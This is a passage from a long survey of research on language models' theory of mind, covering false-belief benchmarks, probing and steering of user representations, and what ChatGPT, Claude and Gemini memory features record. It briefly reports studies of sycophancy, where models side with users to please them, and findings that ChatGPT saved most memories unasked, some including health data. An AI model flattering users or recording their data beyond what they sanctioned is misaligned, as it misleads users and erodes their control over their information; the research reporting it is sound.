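In a 2025 paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues called theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" and raised an objection that would apply even to a perfect set of stories. They distinguished literal theory of mind, predicting what others think or do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to them. If someone playing rock-paper-scissors says that her opponent always plays rock, we expect her to play paper. We can't safely assume the same of a language model. Ackerman reports that Riemer and colleagues found that models did much worse when they had to apply their theory of mind in a repeated game.

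A similar gap appears between naming a mental state and predicting behaviour from it. The SimpleToM benchmark uses short stories and asks about a character's mental state, her next action and whether that action is reasonable. A story of this kind might say that the 8:00 bus no longer runs and that Ana, who hasn't seen the notice, is walking to the stop. The questions would be whether she knows about the change, whether she will wait or turn back, and whether it makes sense for her to wait. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), one small Qwen model answered 83.4 per cent of the mental-state questions correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the behaviour questions. Reasoning step by step didn't help with behaviour (46.6 per cent). Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 62.0 per cent, so part of the problem was that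 the model didn't use a mental state it could have worked out.

Ackerman built a game to test this directly. The model has one teammate and two opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, and then learns which player will have to name the contents of a particular container, such as a bag. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Beforehand, the model can tell another player what is in a container or ask about one, either with a half-point penalty, or it can pass without a penalty. If its teammate has to answer and is wrong about the bag, the model should tell him what is in it. If he is already right, it should pass to avoid the penalty.

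Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some of them both with and without being allowed to write out their reasoning first. Without reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 failed all the tasks, but some newer ones reached human level at judging what other players knew. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. The human baseline was only ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online AI alignment groups and used mainly to check that the game made sense.

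The most informative results come from further tests of the more successful models, again without reasoning. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In another, he kept the story but asked about the players' knowledge instead of requesting an action. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| What the model had to do | Does the teammate know? | Is the teammate's belief true or false? | Does the model itself know? |
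|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an action after reading the story | 89.3 | 64.3 | 53.2 |
| Choose an action from a list of who knows what | 98.1 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| Answer a question about the story | 95.0 | 99.7 | 61.5 |

The 99.7 per cent figure is for what amounts to the Sally-Anne question. Models that could almost always say what their teammate wrongly believed still often chose the wrong action, though they chose well when someone set out the beliefs for them. This matters for a travel assistant because Ana will ask it where the 8:00 bus stops, not what she believes about it.

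The difference between the first two columns suggests that models may be taking a shortcut by telling the answer to every teammate who had left the room. This would work well in the first task, where the teammates who knew the answer had stayed. It would work badly in the second, where a teammate might have gone out and still have a true belief, because nothing changed or because someone put the object back. Ackerman found that without reasoning, models tended to tell the answerer what was in the container whether or not he needed it. A model with that habit could do well on a test with only false beliefs without tracking what anyone believes.

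There is also evidence that the newer models kept track of beliefs. When they answered without reasoning, adding irrelevant events to a story had little effect on their scores, but adding more changes in what the players knew or believed lowered their scores, as we would expect if each change required the model to update something. The last column is harder to explain, because without reasoning even the newest models almost never recognised that they themselves might have missed something while out of the room. Human players seldom made this mistake.

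### When the mistaken person is the user

All these stories are about third parties. An assistant more often has to deal with the beliefs of the person it is talking to, who may simply say what they are. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, created a benchmark called KaBLE to find out whether models can at least acknowledge such a belief. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subjects and altered each one slightly to make a false one. For example, QR codes were invented in Japan, so one of the false sentences is "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994." They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 templates, giving 13,000 questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". These are five of the templates, where p stands for the sentence:

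| Task | Question | Accepted answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fact | Is it true that p? | No or undeterminable |
| Check a user's belief | I believe that p. Is it true that p? | No or undeterminable |
| Confirm a user's belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| Question a user's belief | I believe that p. Do I *really* believe that p? | Yes or undeterminable |
| Confirm someone else's belief | James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes |

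The third question looks easy because the sentence before it gives the answer. In the first version of the research, from October 2024, 15 models correctly confirmed that the user held a stated belief 92.1 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. When the same false beliefs were attributed to James or Mary instead of the user, accuracy was 80.7 per cent.

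The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 98.2 per cent on users' true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and that of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, falls from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Nature Asia's summary of the article, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares average results for models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 with those for GPT-4o and later models. The newer models improved only slightly on users' false beliefs. They were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for the older models. For other people's false beliefs, the loss of accuracy shrank from 15.5 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

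### Is a correction a failure to understand?

Nature Asia notes that models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. The user may well want the correction. If Ana tells an assistant that she believes her bus leaves at 8:00, but it actually leaves at 7:40, the most useful reply is the correct time. People rarely need to be told what they themselves believe, so "Do I believe that p?" is a strange question, and a model trained to be helpful might treat it as a clumsy request to check p.

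The gap between first-person and third-person questions supports this objection. Newer models could evidently process the statement that Mary has a false belief, and changing "Mary" to "I" doesn't make the grammar much harder. But in the first-person version, the mistaken person is present and can benefit from a correction. To correct that person, the model must also have registered that their statement conflicts with the facts.

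But a model can acknowledge a belief and correct it in the same reply, and answering "yes" in KaBLE doesn't endorse p. The benchmark has a separate question for whether p is true, which would also expose the opposite fault of agreeing with users to please them. James Zou, who led the research, gives a more natural example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, which is hard to read as a request for a fact check. He says the model will ask for clarification and explain that the idea is a myth.

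The objection also depends on the model being right about the facts. Suzgun and colleagues told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was true but too recent for its training data. GPT-4o relied on outdated information and failed to confirm that they held this belief.

KaBLE is therefore good evidence that many models from 2024 and 2025 wouldn't reliably report a user's false belief when asked, and weaker evidence that they didn't represent it. A better test would be to ask the model what the user is likely to do next. A model that predicts that Ana will leave home at 7:50 is using her belief, even if it also corrects her.

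*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on another kind of first-person statement, Moore sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like people, most of the models judged these less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. They also accepted a Moore sentence more often if the speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet and so wasn't vouching for it. The increase averaged 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

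Zheng and colleagues found that this probably doesn't show sensitivity to what the speaker believes. They asked each model which sentences a person could say in various states of belief and evidence, and separately which states a person who said each sentence could be in. If the models worked out the second answer by thinking about speakers, it should agree with the first, but often it didn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, so they seem to have recognised a famous philosophical example and applied what they had read about it. Models could do the same on any classic test, including Sally's marble.

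### Forecasting and steering conversations

Benchmarks based on dialogue are less likely to reward a memorised story. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, used real conversations between people, drawn from counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Their test has two parts, both multiple choice with four options:

1. The model reads part of a conversation and identifies a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other person.
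2. The model receives only a description of those six states, without the conversation, and picks the continuation that fits them.

Most of the 14 models scored at least 80 per cent on the first part. On the second, most scored near or below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 83 per cent. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's written reasoning to weaker models, those models' scores rose by up to 76 percentage points.

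Scores below chance are suspicious. A model guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time, so something in the wrong options must have led these models to choose them. Yadav and colleagues designed the wrong options to closely resemble the right one, and they discarded nearly half of the forecasting questions after human review. They report that an expert scored 100 per cent, but on a sample of only 20 questions. The second part is also artificial, since an assistant normally has the conversation in front of it, and the models did steadily better as the researchers restored more of it. That improvement might come from matching topics rather than understanding the speaker, which is why the researchers left the conversation out. The test shows that most of these models couldn't predict what someone would say next from a description of her mental state, though this may hurt their performance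 less in practice than the test suggests.

Liang and Nakamura (2026) went further in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*. Their test, SocialMindChange, measures whether a model can change someone's state of mind. In each story, the model plays one of four characters across five connected scenes and has to choose what to say, for example to keep a discouraged colleague involved without provoking a competitive one. It also has to predict how everyone's beliefs, emotions and intentions will shift afterwards, explain why, and choose a plan for all five scenes.

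People averaged 76.6 per cent and the models 22.4 per cent. The models' average is a poor guide to what language models can do now, because the nine models in the results date from the time of GPT-4o or earlier. GPT-4o did best, averaging 48.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2 per cent, which is so low for a multiple-choice test that it may have had trouble with the answer format. The test also uses invented characters rather than real people whose minds changed. A language model wrote the stories and the characters' changing states, and the researchers derived the correct answers from these. Human reviewers checked the stories and states for plausibility.

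GPT-4o chose the right thing to say in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the mental state involved, but scored only 33 to 41 per cent on questions about how those states would change and why. It could often pick a supportive remark without being able to predict its effect. Many supportive remarks suit almost anyone, whereas predicting their effect requires keeping track of each character.

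Other benchmarks test how models handle people changing their minds. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether a model can judge when another person should revise a belief and what the new belief should be. *When Context Changes* (2026) examines failures to update in 1,200 dialogues about preferences. A user might like jazz at first and later switch to rock, and the model has to give the current preference when asked. Models sometimes gave the old preference even though the user had explicitly replaced it.

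*JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) uses records of 15 people's daily lives, with some invented events added, to test whether models can infer preferences that the people never stated. All 54 models tested, including the newest GPT and Claude releases, were far from solving it. Preferences that showed up only across different areas of a person's life were the hardest to infer.

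## Measurements inside language models: where the model of the user sits

A language model that fails a false-belief test may have no information about the character's belief, or it may have the information and not use it. Researchers often can't tell which from the model's answers alone, so some measure its activations instead. This requires access to the model's internals, so they mostly study open-weight models, usually ones that are small by current standards.

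### Probing and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To find out whether those numbers contain information about a user's income, for example, researchers train a probe:

1. They collect conversations with users whose income they know, or write conversations that suggest a particular income.
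2. They run the model on each conversation and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token.
3. They fit a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the income.
4. They test the classifier on new conversations.

If the probe predicts income accurately, the activations contain information correlated with income. But the researchers added the probe, and the model may never compute anything like it. A probe may also detect something simpler than its label suggests. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", a probe for social class predicts that the user is wealthy. Viegas (2024) used this example in a talk and asked whether such a probe captures an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. A good test would be a message from a mechanic who spent all day repairing a Rolls-Royce, because it would mention the car without suggesting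 that the user is wealthy.

Steering tests whether the model's output depends on the information. Researchers average the activations for low-income users and for high-income users, then add the difference to the activations in a new conversation:

new activations = old activations + α × (low-income average − high-income average)

The number α sets the strength. If the model now suggests cheaper hotels in response to the same words, the added vector must have affected its suggestions. Any large disturbance can change a model's output, though, so researchers compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size. They should also check whether the vector changes other attributes, such as education. Even then, steering shows only that changing the activations can affect the output, not that the model normally relies on that information.

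A model may not fully use the information it contains. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that probes accurately detected a user's age group in a small Llama model. Steering the model towards the correct age group made it better at acting on this information.

### What models assume about their users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot interface that was an early demonstration of both methods. Probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of an open-weight model. A dashboard displayed these estimates during the conversation and let the user change them. A follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found similar directions in several open-weight chatbots.

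A language model wrote TalkTuner's training conversations and conveyed users' demographics mostly through stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tried to separate demographics from stereotypes by training their probes on explicit introductions, such as a user saying that he is 16. They then generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

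The models mostly retained what users had said about themselves when the topics were neutral, but often shifted their estimates towards a different group when the topics suggested one. All three models made this mistake about gender, so if a user said he was a man and then asked about clothing design, the model might identify him as a woman. Steering towards the stated identity largely corrected the problem.

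Each of these probes answers only one question. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder that can answer many, described in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. The decoder is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and a written question about the user, such as what country the user lives in.

The researchers trained it on what they call revealed beliefs, the assumptions about the user implied by the first model's responses. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the first model gives the rate for the euro, and answers "Paris" when the user asks what the capital is, it is treating the user as French. The researchers didn't use the user's real attributes as the correct answers, because the first model might have got them wrong. The largest training set had about 109,000 examples.

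On PRISM, the data set of real conversations used in the preference studies, the decoder identified users' gender with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent from asking the model directly. The decoder matched the gender implied by the model's own responses 73 per cent of the time, so it was better at detecting the model's assumption than the user's actual gender.

Choi and colleagues could run this test only for gender and only on the smaller of their two Llama models. In the other cases, they couldn't find questions that revealed an assumption without strongly biasing it. For example, when a user asked for a story about themselves, the Llama models nearly always made the main character a woman.

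A decoder this capable may do some of the inferring itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, warns that a decoder may reconstruct the original text from the activations and infer an answer from that text. It could then report that a user is French even if the chatbot had never inferred this. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, compress the activations before the decoder receives them, which should make the text harder to reconstruct. Another safeguard is to test whether changing the decoded attribute changes the chatbot's responses. Choi and colleagues found that a decoder attached to one middle layer was often good enough for reading attributes, but reliable steering required one at every layer.

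A model's assumptions about what users want can matter as much as its assumptions about who they are. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models score users on nine scales, including how much the user wanted validation and how likely the user was to be right. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the models' activations. Steering with the probes changed how readily the models sided with users who asked for personal advice.

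The score for the user being right comes closest to a model of the user's beliefs, but it doesn't show what the user is right or wrong about. The labels on the scales may also be misleading. Steering a model to assume the user wanted objectivity made it more sycophantic, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

### Belief Self-Distillation

Researchers usually train a probe to read a model's internal state and only afterwards try to steer the model with it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a single representation for both purposes. The method uses two copies of one language model and keeps the weights of both fixed. The "teacher" receives a conversation. The "student" receives a multiple-choice question about the user and a list of 128 numbers, which is its only source of information about the conversation.

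For a question about income, the training works like this:

1. The researchers put the question to the model after the full conversation and record the probability of each answer. They repeat this with different wordings and orders of the options, then average the results. Call these probabilities *b*.
2. They take the teacher's activations, *h*, at the last token of the conversation in one layer. A matrix, *A*, compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128: *v* = *Ah*.
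3. A second matrix, *B*, expands the 128 numbers to full length, and the researchers add the result to the student's activations: new *h* = old *h* + *Bv*.
4. They record the student's answer probabilities, *b̂*, and adjust *A* and *B* to bring them closer to *b*.

The quantity that training minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over all conversations and attributes:

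D(*b* ‖ *b̂*) = sum over answers of *b* × ln(*b* / *b̂*)

Suppose the model gives low, middle and high income probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after the full conversation, and the student gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.5) + 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.1 × ln(1), or about 0.10. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the model's. The model's own answers provide the targets, so nobody has to label the users.

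Holmov and colleagues applied the method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots and 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety data set. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education, income, political orientation, emotional state, trust in AI, style of interaction and the kind of evidence the user prefers.

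The compression lost little. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.67 on the 128 numbers and 0.70 on the full activations, compared with 0.32 on random vectors. (The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.)

The researchers then steered the models from one value of an attribute to another, such as from male to female, and measured how many of their multiple-choice answers flipped:

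| Model | Steering through the 128 numbers | Steering the raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits were not very selective. In Llama, steering one attribute also flipped 37 per cent of the answers about the other twelve. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since evidence about someone's education is also evidence about their income. But using the method to correct a single mistake about Ana would probably introduce others.

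The comparison with raw steering also somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers fitted *A* and *B* to the same multiple-choice questions they used for scoring but did not fit the raw vectors to them. Effects on ordinary responses would be more convincing. Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a changed film recommendation, but don't report how often such changes occur. They do show that the intent a model infers for its user affects whether it refuses requests.

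Their results also cast doubt on earlier probes. They trained probes in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, using prompts that put short statements such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated tasks. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Such a probe might therefore detect poverty when a user says she is poor but miss whatever the model infers when a user asks how to make a bag of rice last all week.

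Part of the drop may also come from how the natural conversations were labeled. The "correct" answer was whatever the model had chosen in the questionnaire, and some of those choices were probably close to guesses. Still, probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on other natural conversations, so the answers must follow some pattern that the probes trained on explicit statements didn't learn.

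No one checked the models' assumptions against the real users. Llama put 94 per cent of users in the "university" category rather than "school", and Belief Self-Distillation would count as a success if it recovered that assumption perfectly, no matter how many of those users had never been to university. This standard is right for explaining what the model does, but it can't show that the model describes any user accurately.

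The 128-number vectors for different users were also very similar. Holmov and colleagues estimated that only about 20 per cent of their content was specific to the user. The average vector corresponded to a man from Europe with a middle income and no strong political views or emotions. Activations in language models generally have a large common component, so this percentage isn't comparable with the item-mean results from the survey studies. Still, the findings suggest that a model with little information about Ana may start by assuming that she fits this description.

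None of the 13 attributes is a claim that the user believes. Political orientation and trust in AI come closest, but a model could get all 13 right for Ana and still contain no information about which bus she expects.

### Separating a character's belief from the facts

To represent Ana's mistake, a model has to link 8:00 to her and keep it separate from the real departure time. Researchers have studied how models do this in short stories about invented characters.

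Much of the process depends on attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has attention heads, which give every earlier token a weight and copy information mainly from those with the highest weights.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories like one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee". The researchers argue that it does so in these steps:

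1. While processing the story, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup with the token "coffee".
2. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to look back for the matching drink. This returns "the second drink", not yet "coffee".
3. It looks back again to find out what the second drink is.

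To test this, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They copied activations from the end of that run into the end of the original one. When the activations came from a late layer, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the model had already found the word by that layer.

Copying the activations from a middle layer changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers contain something like "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. It would be very hard to explain if the model had just memorised how such stories end.

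If the text states that Carla can see what Bob is doing, another lookback retrieves information about Bob and adds it to what Carla believes. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters. Each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model already answered correctly, so the results explain how models succeed on simple stories but not why they fail on harder ones.

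Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts that state both a belief and a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models they tested could usually complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

Steele and colleagues found that one small part of the activations, which they call a value slot, controlled the model's answers about both the real colour and the colour Anna believed in. When they trained an intervention to change the answer about Anna's belief, it was also 87 to 95 per cent as effective at changing the answer about the real colour. Kobsa's design, by contrast, stored the system's beliefs and the user's in different places.

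Another component, which the researchers call a router, determines which colour the model retrieves when it reaches the question. When they copied in the router from a text about someone's belief that a different object was a different colour, the model gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the other text. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero.

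The same experiments show how misleading a probe can be. In one Qwen model, a probe could distinguish perfectly between colour words from the sentence about Anna's belief and those from the sentence about reality. This did not establish that the model uses the information at the colour word to keep belief and fact apart. The part of the activations that controlled the colour worked the same way for both, and the model chose between them at the question.

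The models could fill the slot either from a direct statement of Anna's belief or by inferring her belief from what she had seen. When they inferred it, changing which event she saw changed their answer about 99 per cent of the time. When the text stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she saw made almost no difference. An assistant might likewise learn what departure time Ana expects from her own words, or infer it from her having seen only last year's timetable.

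These mechanisms may have little to do with minds in particular. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem:

- **A belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where will Alice look for it?
- **A photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
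- **A computer program.** One variable holds a copy of a list, and the original list then changes. What does the copy contain?

In each of the three problems, something preserves an old value after the current one changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, many of the same attention heads in the middle layers responded to this mismatch in all three. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 between problems. Other heads, mostly in later layers, then retrieved the answer.

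Sahin and colleagues also steered the mismatch heads with vectors computed from each kind of problem. On questions about Alice's belief, the photograph vector had a slightly larger effect than the belief vector (23.2 against 20.9 on their scale), and the program vector had a smaller effect (15.6). The vectors transferred less well to questions about photographs and programs.

The model's correct answer about Alice's belief need not be accidental. If beliefs are stored representations, as representationalists think, an outdated belief resembles an outdated photograph. But Alice also makes plans and draws conclusions, and a model can't predict from a mismatch alone whether she will search the next street or give up and go home.

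A model also has to attribute the mismatch to the right person, which OLMo 2 didn't reliably do in Rivière and colleagues' tests. A general mismatch detector could cause this kind of error, although nobody has shown that it did. Sahin and colleagues tested only two models and three story templates, and they acknowledge that the models may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### From characters to users

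These experiments on belief all concern characters in a text. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a blog post, instead studied the beliefs of users in conversation. It used 121 claims that people are often wrong about, such as that honey goes bad or that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. These simulated users revealed their view, talked about something else for several turns, and then asked a neutral question about the claim.

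At that point, a probe on Qwen3-8B could identify the user's view with 81.7 per cent accuracy, even for claims that weren't in its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 57.9 per cent, so the probe was detecting more than vocabulary.

The author then blocked attention from the end of the conversation to the user's original remark. The probe's accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80 per cent. The model seems to have retrieved the user's belief from her remark when the subject came up again, much as it would with a story, instead of keeping a continuous record of it.

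Steering the model from "the user disbelieves this" to "the user believes this" had no reliable effect on its responses. The direction that separated believers from disbelievers also differed greatly from one claim to another, so there may be no general direction for a user's belief in a model of this size. The post shows that the activations contained information about what a simulated user believed, but not that the model used it.

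Nobody seems to have done even this much with a real user's beliefs. Choi and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues used real conversations, but they studied attributes such as gender and income. A proper test would need people to state their beliefs before talking to the model, to give researchers an independent record. If Ana had reported that she expected an 8:00 bus, researchers could try to change only the model's representation of her belief to 7:40, then check that the model stopped warning her but still gave the correct time when she asked.

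If models do depend on looking back, they can retrieve Ana's belief only while her words are still in the prompt. If she mentions the 8:00 bus on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the assistant has nothing to look back at unless it saved a note.

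## Observation of deployed assistants: what their memories record

Most assistants that remember their users from one conversation to the next do so in roughly four steps:

1. During a conversation or afterwards, a language model writes notes or a summary about the user.
2. The company stores this text with the user's account.
3. When the user sends a new message, the system selects stored text that looks relevant.
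4. It adds the selected text to the prompt, and the model processes it along with the message.

The model therefore starts each conversation with the same weights, but with a few extra lines about Ana in its prompt. (Companies may also use conversations to train later models. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users with personal accounts can turn this off.) Unlike activations, the stored text is in ordinary language, so researchers can read what an assistant has recorded about real people.

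### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the assistant saved separate notes during conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the system that has largely replaced those notes. A background process reviews many past conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. Users can read and correct this summary, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. A list under a response may show which past chat, file or email contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that this list can also be incomplete.

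Claude saves notes during the conversation and sorts them into topics, which users can read, edit or delete one by one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't save anything about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns this on. So by default, Claude's memory would probably include Ana's bus but not her view of the carbon tax.

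Google began offering a similar page for its Gemini assistant in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. The feature is officially for American adults with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the US. Gemini can also draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history if the user connects them.

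Deleting a fact can be difficult because it may be stored in several places. In ChatGPT and Claude, a note can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini found in a connected app to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information, since Gemini could get it again from either.

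Users can also move an assistant's memories of them to another service. They paste a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored, and then paste the list into the new one. The new assistant's notes are therefore summaries of the old assistant's notes. With the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks for the date of each entry "if available" and for their own words "where possible". Claude then extracts its own notes from the list and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes much the same procedure, which isn't available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

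### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM Web Conference, is the most detailed study of these notes. The researchers analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the US, who had obtained copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and donated them for research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

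Only 4 per cent of the entries followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without an explicit request. A keyword search will miss some requests, but probably too few to change the overall result. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* nevertheless describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's current main page on memory mentions both requested and unrequested memories.

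About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names. Seven per cent contained data that the law specially protects, most often about health, although OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unasked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100.

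The researchers also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries. Nearly three quarters of these concerned desires, including preferences and goals, and only 11 per cent concerned beliefs, or about 6 per cent of all entries. The figure for beliefs is probably too high, because the category also covered people's values and their ideas of themselves. The published example of a belief is a note that a user relies on ChatGPT's advice because they have little access to doctors. A note filed under "knowledge" is closer to what a tutoring program would need. It records that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and then learned that it is a project management tool.

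ChatGPT's memory at that time therefore mostly recorded what people wanted. This is reasonable for an assistant that helps with tasks, but it means ChatGPT would probably record Ana's mistake about the timetable only as part of a note about something else, such as her commute.

### How closely the notes followed the conversations

Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. The figure is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so ChatGPT's own wording could count as support. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well each memory followed from the text, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

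| Text compared with the note | Words of the note found there | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the note | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier notes from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including earlier notes | 84% | 4.25 |

The ratings are better evidence than the word counts, since "Ana loves buses" and "Ana hates buses" share most of their words. Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77 per cent of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. It rated some notes too low because it couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

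One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated the note as weakly supported. It may well be true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party. The larger problem is that the note omits the request, so a model that reads it later can't distinguish this guess from something the user said.

The participants were not asked whether the notes about them were true, so the study shows only how accurately the notes reflected their conversations. It does not show how often the notes changed ChatGPT's later responses. The participants may not be typical users, because they were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research, and each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT.

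The finding that assistants create most of the notes themselves seems to hold more widely. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT had created over 95 per cent of them unprompted.

Both studies describe the older system of separate notes. The summary is now the default, although users can switch back where OpenAI offers the option. Some users would rather have kept the notes. In a forum thread titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that they had relied on the old list to configure the assistant. The change has also made ChatGPT's memory harder to study. Zaman and Hoque found that the data users can download no longer seem to include memory entries.

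### What a note leaves out

Suppose Ana writes to her assistant, "A colleague told me last spring that the 8:00 bus would keep running, so I think I can still catch it." The assistant saves "User takes the 8:00 bus." The note omits that Ana heard this from a colleague, that she heard it months ago, and that she wasn't sure of it. A reader also can't tell from the note whether there is an 8:00 bus or Ana only believes there is.

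Designers have known how to avoid some of this since Grundy, which kept justifications with each entry. ChatGPT's list of sources can similarly link to the original conversation if it still exists. Gemini can also label responses that used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is occasionally wrong.

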